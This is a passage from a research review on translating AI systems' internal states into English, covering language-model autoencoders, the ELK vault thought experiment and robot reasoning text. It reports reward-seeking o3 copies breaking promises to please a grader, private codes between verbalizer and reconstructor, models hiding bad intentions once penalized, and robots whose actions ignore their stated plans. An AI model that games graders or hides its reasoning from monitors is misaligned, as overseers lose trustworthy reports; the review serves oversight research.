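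Zhang and Turner quote Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, in which the text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about details. False claims were usually still related to the text. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

Chalnev's verbalizer made similar substitutions. Partway through a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, it described Sarah giving away marbles. The activation may have recorded that a girl was giving away some objects, but not her name or what the objects were. A verbalizer trained to write concrete sentences would then have to supply those details itself, as with the ball.

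Dingeto (2026, *Train the Model, Not the Reader*) tested how much each claim in a description affected reconstruction by changing claims one at a time. Only about 2% of 1,517 claims made a clear difference. This is a lower bound, because the test also missed most cases of a topic the activation was known to contain. Still, paraphrasing the descriptions hardly affected reconstruction, while masking their content words ruined it, so the reconstruction score seems to depend mainly on a description's general meaning.

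Zhang and Turner then had Claude write deliberately false summaries for the initial training. The resulting autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one trained on ordinary summaries. Only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary one, which had started at 21%. The FVE probably stayed high partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and much of the reconstruction depends on that word. An autoencoder trained on only the final paragraph of each summary, which covers the last word, still reached 0.67.

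Researchers disagree about whether training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the rate stayed roughly flat, while Lek and colleagues found it rose as reconstruction improved in three open models. Neither result suggests that longer training will solve the problem. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on their book-period test fell late in training while reconstruction kept improving.

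Rewarding truth directly works better. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 training iterations in which a language model rewarded claims that the text confirmed and penalized claims that the text contradicted. The proportion of accurate claims rose substantially, with little loss on most other tests. But when they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The reward also covers only claims that someone can check against the text, so a verbalizer could learn to get those right while still inventing claims about what the model was planning.

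A supervisor can also look for recurring claims, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. Deleting true claims from a description also hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging a single claim. They advise reading descriptions for their themes and confirming important findings by other means.

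### Editing a description and watching the behaviour

The reconstructor can turn any text into a vector, so one way to confirm a finding is to edit the description and see whether the target's behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the model's state at the end of that line, before it had written anything, mentioned a rabbit.

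They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". Then they passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the activation:

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

h → h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels errors common to both. At a sufficient strength, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the endings were garbled. Simply replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6.

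This shows that the reconstructor had linked "mouse" to a direction that affects what the model writes. It is weaker evidence that the model had planned on "rabbit", because adding a mouse-like vector might produce mice in any poem. Applying the same vector to a poem unrelated to rabbits would help separate the two explanations.

A second experiment avoided this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The descriptions of its activations mentioned the reward. The researchers edited these descriptions to say that even numbers were penalized, then added the resulting difference to the activation at a single position. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector, a control that Zhang's test on IRIS lacked. The edit didn't mention any particular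 answer, so it couldn't have worked just by making a word more likely. However, the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state affects the choice, but not that it must be a belief about rewards. The added vector might work like an extra instruction in the prompt. The causal result may be enough for a supervisor who wants to know whether the agent relied on something. But it supports only the edited part of the description, because the rest was not tested.

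### What the audits add

Anthropic has used these descriptions to examine models before release, and other evidence later confirmed some of them. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

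In another test, an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), without access to the model's training data, it succeeded 12–15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights contained the same motive, and it may have drawn on them instead of reading the motive from the activation. An auditor would find the description useful either way, but the result is weak evidence that the verbalizer translates activations. Torrielli and colleagues' test is stronger on this point because the same verbalizer described copies with different secrets.

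Descriptions of what a model suspects are harder to check. On 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark, the descriptions suggested that Claude knew it was being tested, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Making the prompts more realistic lowered such rates or left them unchanged. Šekrst and Geld object that the same pattern would appear if the state recorded only that a prompt looks artificial.

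### Hidden codes

A verbalizer and reconstructor that train together could develop a private code, as the agents that exchanged neuralese did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow with training. These tests detect codes that depend on exact wording but would miss one carried by the content. For example, if "Sarah" consistently stood for Alice, the French translation would still say "Sarah".

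Replacing the reconstructor is a better test of whether it relies on a code shared with the verbalizer. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on artificial stories and marketplace scenes whose content was known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer wrote some false words that the reconstructor depended on. With an independently trained reconstructor, the proportion of these coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect.

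Private conventions seem to be less of a problem in the released models. Denamganaï used a reconstructor from another model family to compare descriptions with candidate accounts of a conversation. It did no worse than Qwen's own reconstructor on Qwen's descriptions, but somewhat worse than Gemma's on Gemma's descriptions, which suggests that Gemma's describer and reconstructor had developed some private conventions. Such conventions did not explain why readers of either model's descriptions were so poor at distinguishing true accounts from false ones.

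### Telling a true account from a near miss

In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) ask for evaluations that are hard to game. Denamganaï's evaluation is one candidate. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts, then changed one or two claims in each to produce up to eight false versions. Another language model read only the autoencoder's description and had to pick the true account.

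Denamganaï measured how much of the gap between a baseline and a perfect score each reader closed. The baseline was the reader's score when given a description of a different conversation. Reading the right description closed 12% of the gap for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, while reading the conversation itself closed 92–100%. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from. On that easier task, readers closed 58–74% of the gap for Qwen, depending on how they used the activation or its description.

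Denamganaï also tested whether the descriptions showed when a hint had influenced a model's answer, which a supervisor can't determine from the conversation alone. The models answered multiple-choice questions containing a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and then answered them again without it to check whether the hint had changed the answer. A linear probe on the activations could partly distinguish the cases where it had from those where it hadn't, with an AUROC of 0.72–0.73 for Qwen and 0.76–0.87 for Gemma. None of the 1,095 descriptions mentioned a hint.

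The activation therefore carried information about what the model had relied on that the description left out. Denamganaï examined only one position in each text, so a description of the activation at another position might have included it. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on their test of hints stopped improving early in training. They suggest that activations may contain little such information. Denamganaï's probe results make that explanation less likely, although they come from different models.

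### What a robot would need

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published natural language autoencoder for a vision, protein, game-playing or robot network. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) comes closest among game-playing systems. It feeds the hidden states of Leela, a strong chess network, into a small general-purpose language model that writes about the position. The system turns a chessboard into text, so rebuilding Leela's hidden states from that text would require another network.

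*Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) is about aligning a robot's action representations with language. It includes a probe that predicts which of 17 verbs fits a movement, using the actions, the images at the movement's start and end, or both. A similar probe could test whether a robot's rebuilt latent states still distinguish a push from a pull, which a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee.

The first obstacle to using this method on a robot is that neither the verbalizer nor the reconstructor could start as a copy of the target. The verbalizer would have to be a separate language model with an adapter, like the linear layer in FOREWARN, and the reconstructor would need an output layer that produces the robot's latent states.

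The initial summaries are a bigger problem. Claude could write them because it could read the text that produced each activation. A VLM could similarly caption a robot's camera images, but the captions would describe the picture, not what the robot remembers or expects. Zhang and Turner's results suggest that later training would do little to correct these captions. Descriptions generated from a simulator's records would at least be true, though they could mention objects the robot had never seen.

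Squared error is also a questionable target. It gives the most weight to whatever varies most in the latent state, which in a world model trained on pixels might be the lighting or the colour of the wall. Researchers could instead pass the rebuilt state to the robot's policy π and penalize any change in its choice of action:

KL(π(· | h) ‖ π(· | R(d))).

This would favour descriptions of what the policy uses, but they could still be false, because a private code could preserve the robot's actions just as well. It would also ignore anything that doesn't affect the next action, such as a cup the robot will need in a minute, so it would probably work best alongside the ordinary loss.

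Anthropic's verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which is too slow for a robot that makes several decisions a second. A supervisor would have to choose a few moments to examine.

Other parts of the method should be easier with a robot. A verbalizer can't copy a camera image word for word, as it can with text, although it could still just caption the image. In a simulator, a program could check many of the claims about the scene. Researchers could also change "the left door is open" to "the right door is open" in a description, add the resulting vector to the latent state and see which way the robot turns. If the world model has a decoder, they could check that the edit moved the opening without changing the wall.

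Reconstruction would also give a supervisor an estimate of how much the descriptions leave out, which most other translation methods don't provide. If a robot's descriptions reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.7, 30% of the variance in its latent states would be missing from the rebuilt vectors. Some of that loss would come from errors in the reconstructor, and some might be information that English has no words for.

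## Separate translators, self-explaining agents and their incentives

A supervisor can get descriptions of a robot from a separate translator, or from the robot itself if its designers trained it to write out its reasoning. Either way, someone has to decide which sentences to reward during training, and reporting what the latent state contains may not be the easiest way to earn that reward. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a thought experiment to show how a translator could learn to tell people only what they would have believed anyway.

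### The vault and its two reporters

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A model called the predictor takes the video so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure tries many plans and picks one whose predicted video people like.

Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. Suppose that in one such plan a thief takes a diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the security camera, so the video that a predictor generates shows a safe diamond. To predict that video, the predictor presumably had to compute that the picture would be there. Eliciting latent knowledge means putting the predictor's record of the tampering into words.

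Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a translator that answers questions such as "is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's latent state. People supply the training answers for situations simple enough to judge with confidence. Two very different reporters could result:

- **The direct translator** finds the parts of the latent state that record where the diamond is and puts them into words.
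- **The human simulator** uses only the predicted video and the actions. It works out what a person would conclude from them and gives that as its answer.

Let v be the video, a the actions and z the latent state. An annotator sees only v and a, so the label is some function H(v, a). The human simulator computes H, while the direct translator computes an answer T(z). Training can't tell them apart, for the following reasons:

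1. In the easy training examples, people judge correctly, so T(z) = H(v, a) and both reporters have the same loss.
2. More examples of this kind add nothing to the difference between them.
3. Examples that fool the annotators make matters worse. If 10 labels in 1,000 are wrong, the human simulator matches all 1,000 and an otherwise perfect direct translator matches 990.
4. Once training is over, the search procedure finds the plan with the picture. The direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

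A control without the latent state wouldn't reveal the problem. The label H depends only on the video v and the actions a, so I(H; z | v, a) = 0, and a capable enough control that receives both would predict the labels perfectly. The latent state z would then appear to add nothing, even if training had produced the direct translator. To tell the two reporters apart, researchers need cases in which a person would be fooled but someone knows the true answer.

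In a simulated world, such cases are easy to make. A programmer can hang a picture of a ball in front of the robot's camera and label the scene "no ball". This would expose a human simulator that mistakes pictures for real objects, but not one whose errors come from some trick the programmer didn't think of.

### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues considered a series of remedies and rejected a training method if they could describe one plausible case in which it produced a bad reporter.

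| Remedy | Why it might favour direct translation | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Have a person tamper with the vault and label the result | The operator knows about tricks that an observer would miss | The reporter simulates a more careful observer, who catches every human trick but nothing beyond human understanding |
| Have AI assistants improve people's understanding first | People can then label more kinds of tampering | Training a predictor may discover things faster than assisted people can learn them |
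| Penalize complex reporters | A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human judgement | If the predictor is large enough, translating it is more complex still |
| Penalize computation | The direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | Human judgement may be cheap to simulate on the training examples |
| Penalize reading late stages of the predictor's computation | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out the video | A thief may fake the camera image before deciding whether to steal, which settles what people will believe before it settles what is true |
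| Check answers across many similar situations | A human simulator reports tampering only where people could notice it | The reporter learns to pass the checks |

In early 2022 the researchers' organisation, the Alignment Research Center, invited further ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. One idea was to penalize abrupt changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose that, in a series of cases, a thief raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, and so on. The human simulator reports the theft until the screen goes up between two frames, and then suddenly reports that all is well. However, the direct translator's answers may also change abruptly, because the latent state itself may. If the latent state resembles a list of sentences, adding a "not" makes a small change to the list but a large change to the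 world it describes.

Another idea was to reward the reporter for answers that help a second AI reconstruct the predictor's internal state. The reporter could defeat this by hiding information in its phrasing, much as a verbalizer and a reconstructor can develop a private code.

These counterexamples show that a translator's good scores on questions people can check are weak evidence about its answers to questions they can't check. They are only hypothetical, and none shows that a real translator has become a human simulator.

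Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, but the clearest later result is negative. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a training strategy that doesn't favor some robustly capable agents over others can't produce an honest one with certainty, even if every evaluation during training is correct. The proof doesn't rule out strategies that make honesty likely, or that favor some agents based on their internal workings. It also assumes that developers and agent divide the world into the same variables, so it doesn't address the possibility that the agent's code has no counterpart in English.

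*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead varies the quality of oversight while training a language model and includes that quality in the model's input, in the hope that the model will behave in use as it would under an ideal evaluator. It is still uncertain whether this works, because it depends on how the model generalizes to an evaluator it never had in training.

### Robots that write before they act

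The alternative is to have the agent produce the text itself. Vision-language-action (VLA) models are robot policies built by further training a VLM to output motor commands, so they are not non-linguistic agents in the way Dreamer is. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained one to write out its reasoning before each action. The text always has the same parts:

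- the task in other words, a plan, and the current step of the plan
- the next movement, such as "move left", with a short reason
- the position of the gripper and of each object in the image

The action comes last, so the network can use everything it has just written when computing it.

The training data came from an existing collection of recordings in which people operated a robot arm to demonstrate movements. Software calculated the direction of each movement from the recording, and Gemini then wrote a plan and reasoning to match it. The policy therefore learns from accounts of somebody else's behaviour, as with the think-aloud rationales for *Frogger*.

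Over 314 trials per method, writing the reasoning raised success from 44% to 66% with a familiar camera view and from 30% to 64% with an unfamiliar one. A version that wrote only about the steps of the task, without positions or movements, reached 48% with each view. Writing the reasoning makes the policy slower, because it has to generate about 350 tokens per action instead of 7.

The text also helped people find and correct mistakes. When the robot was told to pick up a screwdriver but reached for a hammer, its text had labelled the hammer as the screwdriver. On the hardest tasks, a person could interrupt once per trial with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the reasoning to match, and the success rate rose from 32% to 80%. Zawalski and colleagues warn that the policy could still write one plan and carry out another.

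Better performance doesn't show that the actions depend on the text. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, left the reasoning out of some training examples so that the policy could also act without writing. On a set of 90 simulated tasks, this policy succeeded 89.4% of the time without writing, compared with 90.8% for one that always wrote its reasoning. Most of the benefit on these tasks evidently came from learning to produce the text. Writing still helped on more varied tasks with a real robot, which picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle more often when it didn't write.

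*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) also leaves out reasoning during training, explicitly so that the policy won't need the text to act. This makes sense for a robot that has to act quickly, but it removes one reason to read the text.

### Whether the actions follow the words

One way to test whether a policy's actions depend on its reasoning is to cut the reasoning short. *Fast ECoT* (2025) forces the policy to act after each step of its reasoning and measures how far the action differs from the one it takes after the full text. A large difference shows that the later steps affect the action, but the effect may not come from what those steps mean.

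In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) changed only the content of a policy's reasoning. They trained a separate model to predict, while the policy was still writing, whether its reasoning would turn out correct, and used this model to steer the policy towards better wording.

This raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0% in Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. The collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7% on 300 difficult clips in a simulator. In one scene, the model had planned to drive on because the light for traffic going straight was green, although its own turn arrow was yellow. When the researchers substituted text about the arrow, the model planned to slow to a stop.

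Steering had a different effect on DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm. It raised the accuracy of the model's statements about whether it was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task success stayed at about 78%. Before steering, when the model's text stated an intention to grasp or release, the gripper moved accordingly 9.0% of the time, moved the other way 14.9% of the time and hardly moved the rest of the time. In some cases the gripper may have stayed still because the arm hadn't reached the object yet, but the opposite movements are harder to reconcile with the stated intention.

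Karnik and colleagues then replaced DeepThinkVLA's reasoning in 100 episodes. The model succeeded in 86% of episodes with its own text, 89% with correct text, 91% with the intended actions in the text reversed, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. None of these differences was statistically significant. The replacements changed about a fifth to a quarter of the gripper commands, so the text affected the model's actions, but not in the way its meaning would predict.

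Yet on the same policy, *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found that the meaning of the reasoning text mattered a great deal. The researchers gave the policy an instruction naming the wrong object, for example "turn on the cream cheese box" in place of "turn on the stove". They then either let the policy reason from this instruction or inserted the reasoning it would have written for the correct one. The success rate was 47.8 percentage points higher with the inserted reasoning, though still 38.0 points below normal.

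The two results are compatible. Trinh and colleagues used ten tasks set in the same scene, so once the instruction was wrong, only the inserted text specified the goal. In Karnik and colleagues' test, the instruction was correct throughout, so the policy could get the goal from it whatever its reasoning contained. A policy can thus use its reasoning as a second instruction when the original one is wrong, but largely ignore it when the original is correct, which is the usual situation for a supervisor.

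The evidence on driving is also mixed. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with text prescribing incompatible manoeuvres, and the model's planned path didn't change. This test covered a single scene, so it is weaker evidence than Karnik and colleagues' 300 clips, but it shows that the model doesn't always follow its text. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared Alpamayo on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often planned better paths even where its reasoning was no better or had become worse.

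A robot's actions can also differ from its text because it executes its plan poorly. *Do What You Say* reports that its policy's written plans were always correct on familiar tasks, and that most failures came from actions that didn't carry them out. In that case the text may accurately report the plan but mislead anyone who uses it to predict what the robot will do.

### Access and reward

The best argument for a self-explaining agent is that it already uses its own internal representations, whereas Ministral could hardly decode Llama's vectors without better training. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found this advantage for all three kinds of explanation it tested, including explanations of the effects of replacing a model's activations or removing part of its input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour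 helped others predict that behaviour more than explanations from other models did, even when the other models were stronger.

But the advantage doesn't always appear. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's answer. After training on the same data, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites another negative result, in which models were no better at identifying their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls randomness) than at identifying that of other models. When an outsider can learn as much from the same experiments, a separate translator is at little disadvantage.

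Access is also worth little if the reward favours something else. Suppose designers train an agent to maximize

E[R_task + λ R_text],

where R_text scores its explanations and λ sets their weight. If a person assigns R_text from the video and the text alone, the best explanation is whatever that person finds convincing. The agent then has the same incentive as the human simulator, despite its access to the truth. Setting λ to zero doesn't make the text neutral, because the action depends on it. If writing "the cup is slippery" makes the robot grip more carefully and succeed more often, training will reinforce that sentence for dry cups too.

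*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can learn to pursue a grader's approval over what their developers want. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from an experimental training run without safety training, and trained copies of them on invented documents about what the grader rewards. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise and finishing a coding task. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

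The experiment tested actions, so it doesn't prove that a robot would shape its explanations in this way, but a grader can score explanations too. In related tests, two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts but mentioned the grader in their reasoning in only 30–32%, so they took some of those actions without mentioning it.

Designers can choose a better R_text. Foutter and colleagues trained a critic to check whether a driving model's description fits the scene, its reason fits the description, and its path fits both the reason and the chosen manoeuvre. Adding the critic's score to the reward raised the share of outputs that passed every check from 43.4% to 61.4%, while the error in the planned path grew by about 4%. They prove that a model that chooses its actions through its text would pass a perfect version of these checks. They acknowledge that passing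 doesn't prove a model works this way, because it could decide by some other route and then write a consistent explanation.

A stricter method is to reward an agent for correctly predicting the result of an experiment. Researchers could edit a robot's latent state so that it records the left door as shut, see whether the robot turns right, and reward the robot if it had predicted what it would do. The robot would get no reward for a convincing explanation unless its prediction was also correct. This method works only for questions that someone can test by experiment. Researchers could also train a separate translator on the same results.

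### When a translator's words start to count

The best argument for a separate translator is that its training need not give the agent an incentive to influence the translator's descriptions. If researchers freeze the agent, or block the gradient as Das and colleagues did, the agent is not penalized for an unfavorable description. The translator may still become a human simulator, but the agent has not learned to help it mislead anyone.

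That neutrality starts to weaken once the descriptions are used to select actions, as FOREWARN's narrations are. Suppose a policy proposes 100 plans, of which 20 would break something, and the translator wrongly describes one of those 20 as safe but is right about the other 99 plans. If the system picks at random among the 81 plans described as safe, it will pick the bad one about 1.2% of the time. If it picks the fastest, and the bad plan is fastest because it knocks a vase out of the way, it will pick that plan every time. This happens without the policy learning anything, because the search selects the plan that the translator got wrong. The search procedure in the vault would likewise select plans that a faulty reporter misdescribed.

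Training puts pressure on the agent itself once its reward depends on the descriptions. Blocking the gradient then no longer protects the translator, because reinforcement learning needs only the score. The robot can raise its score by behaving more safely or by finding dangerous actions that the translator misses. If training can also change the latent state, the robot can learn to represent the same dangerous action so that the translator describes it as safe. Similarly, penalizing a model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning can teach it to stop revealing them while still misbehaving.

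Engineers can create the same pressure by hand. If they discard every version of a robot whose descriptions look worrying and keep the first whose descriptions look fine, they are selecting for reassuring descriptions, even though the loss function never included the descriptions.

One precaution is to train a second translator and keep its output out of the robot's action selection and training. If the first translator's descriptions become more reassuring while the second's don't, the robot has probably adapted to the first. The comparison would miss any blind spot the two share, so the second translator should learn from different evidence, such as simulator records instead of human judgements.
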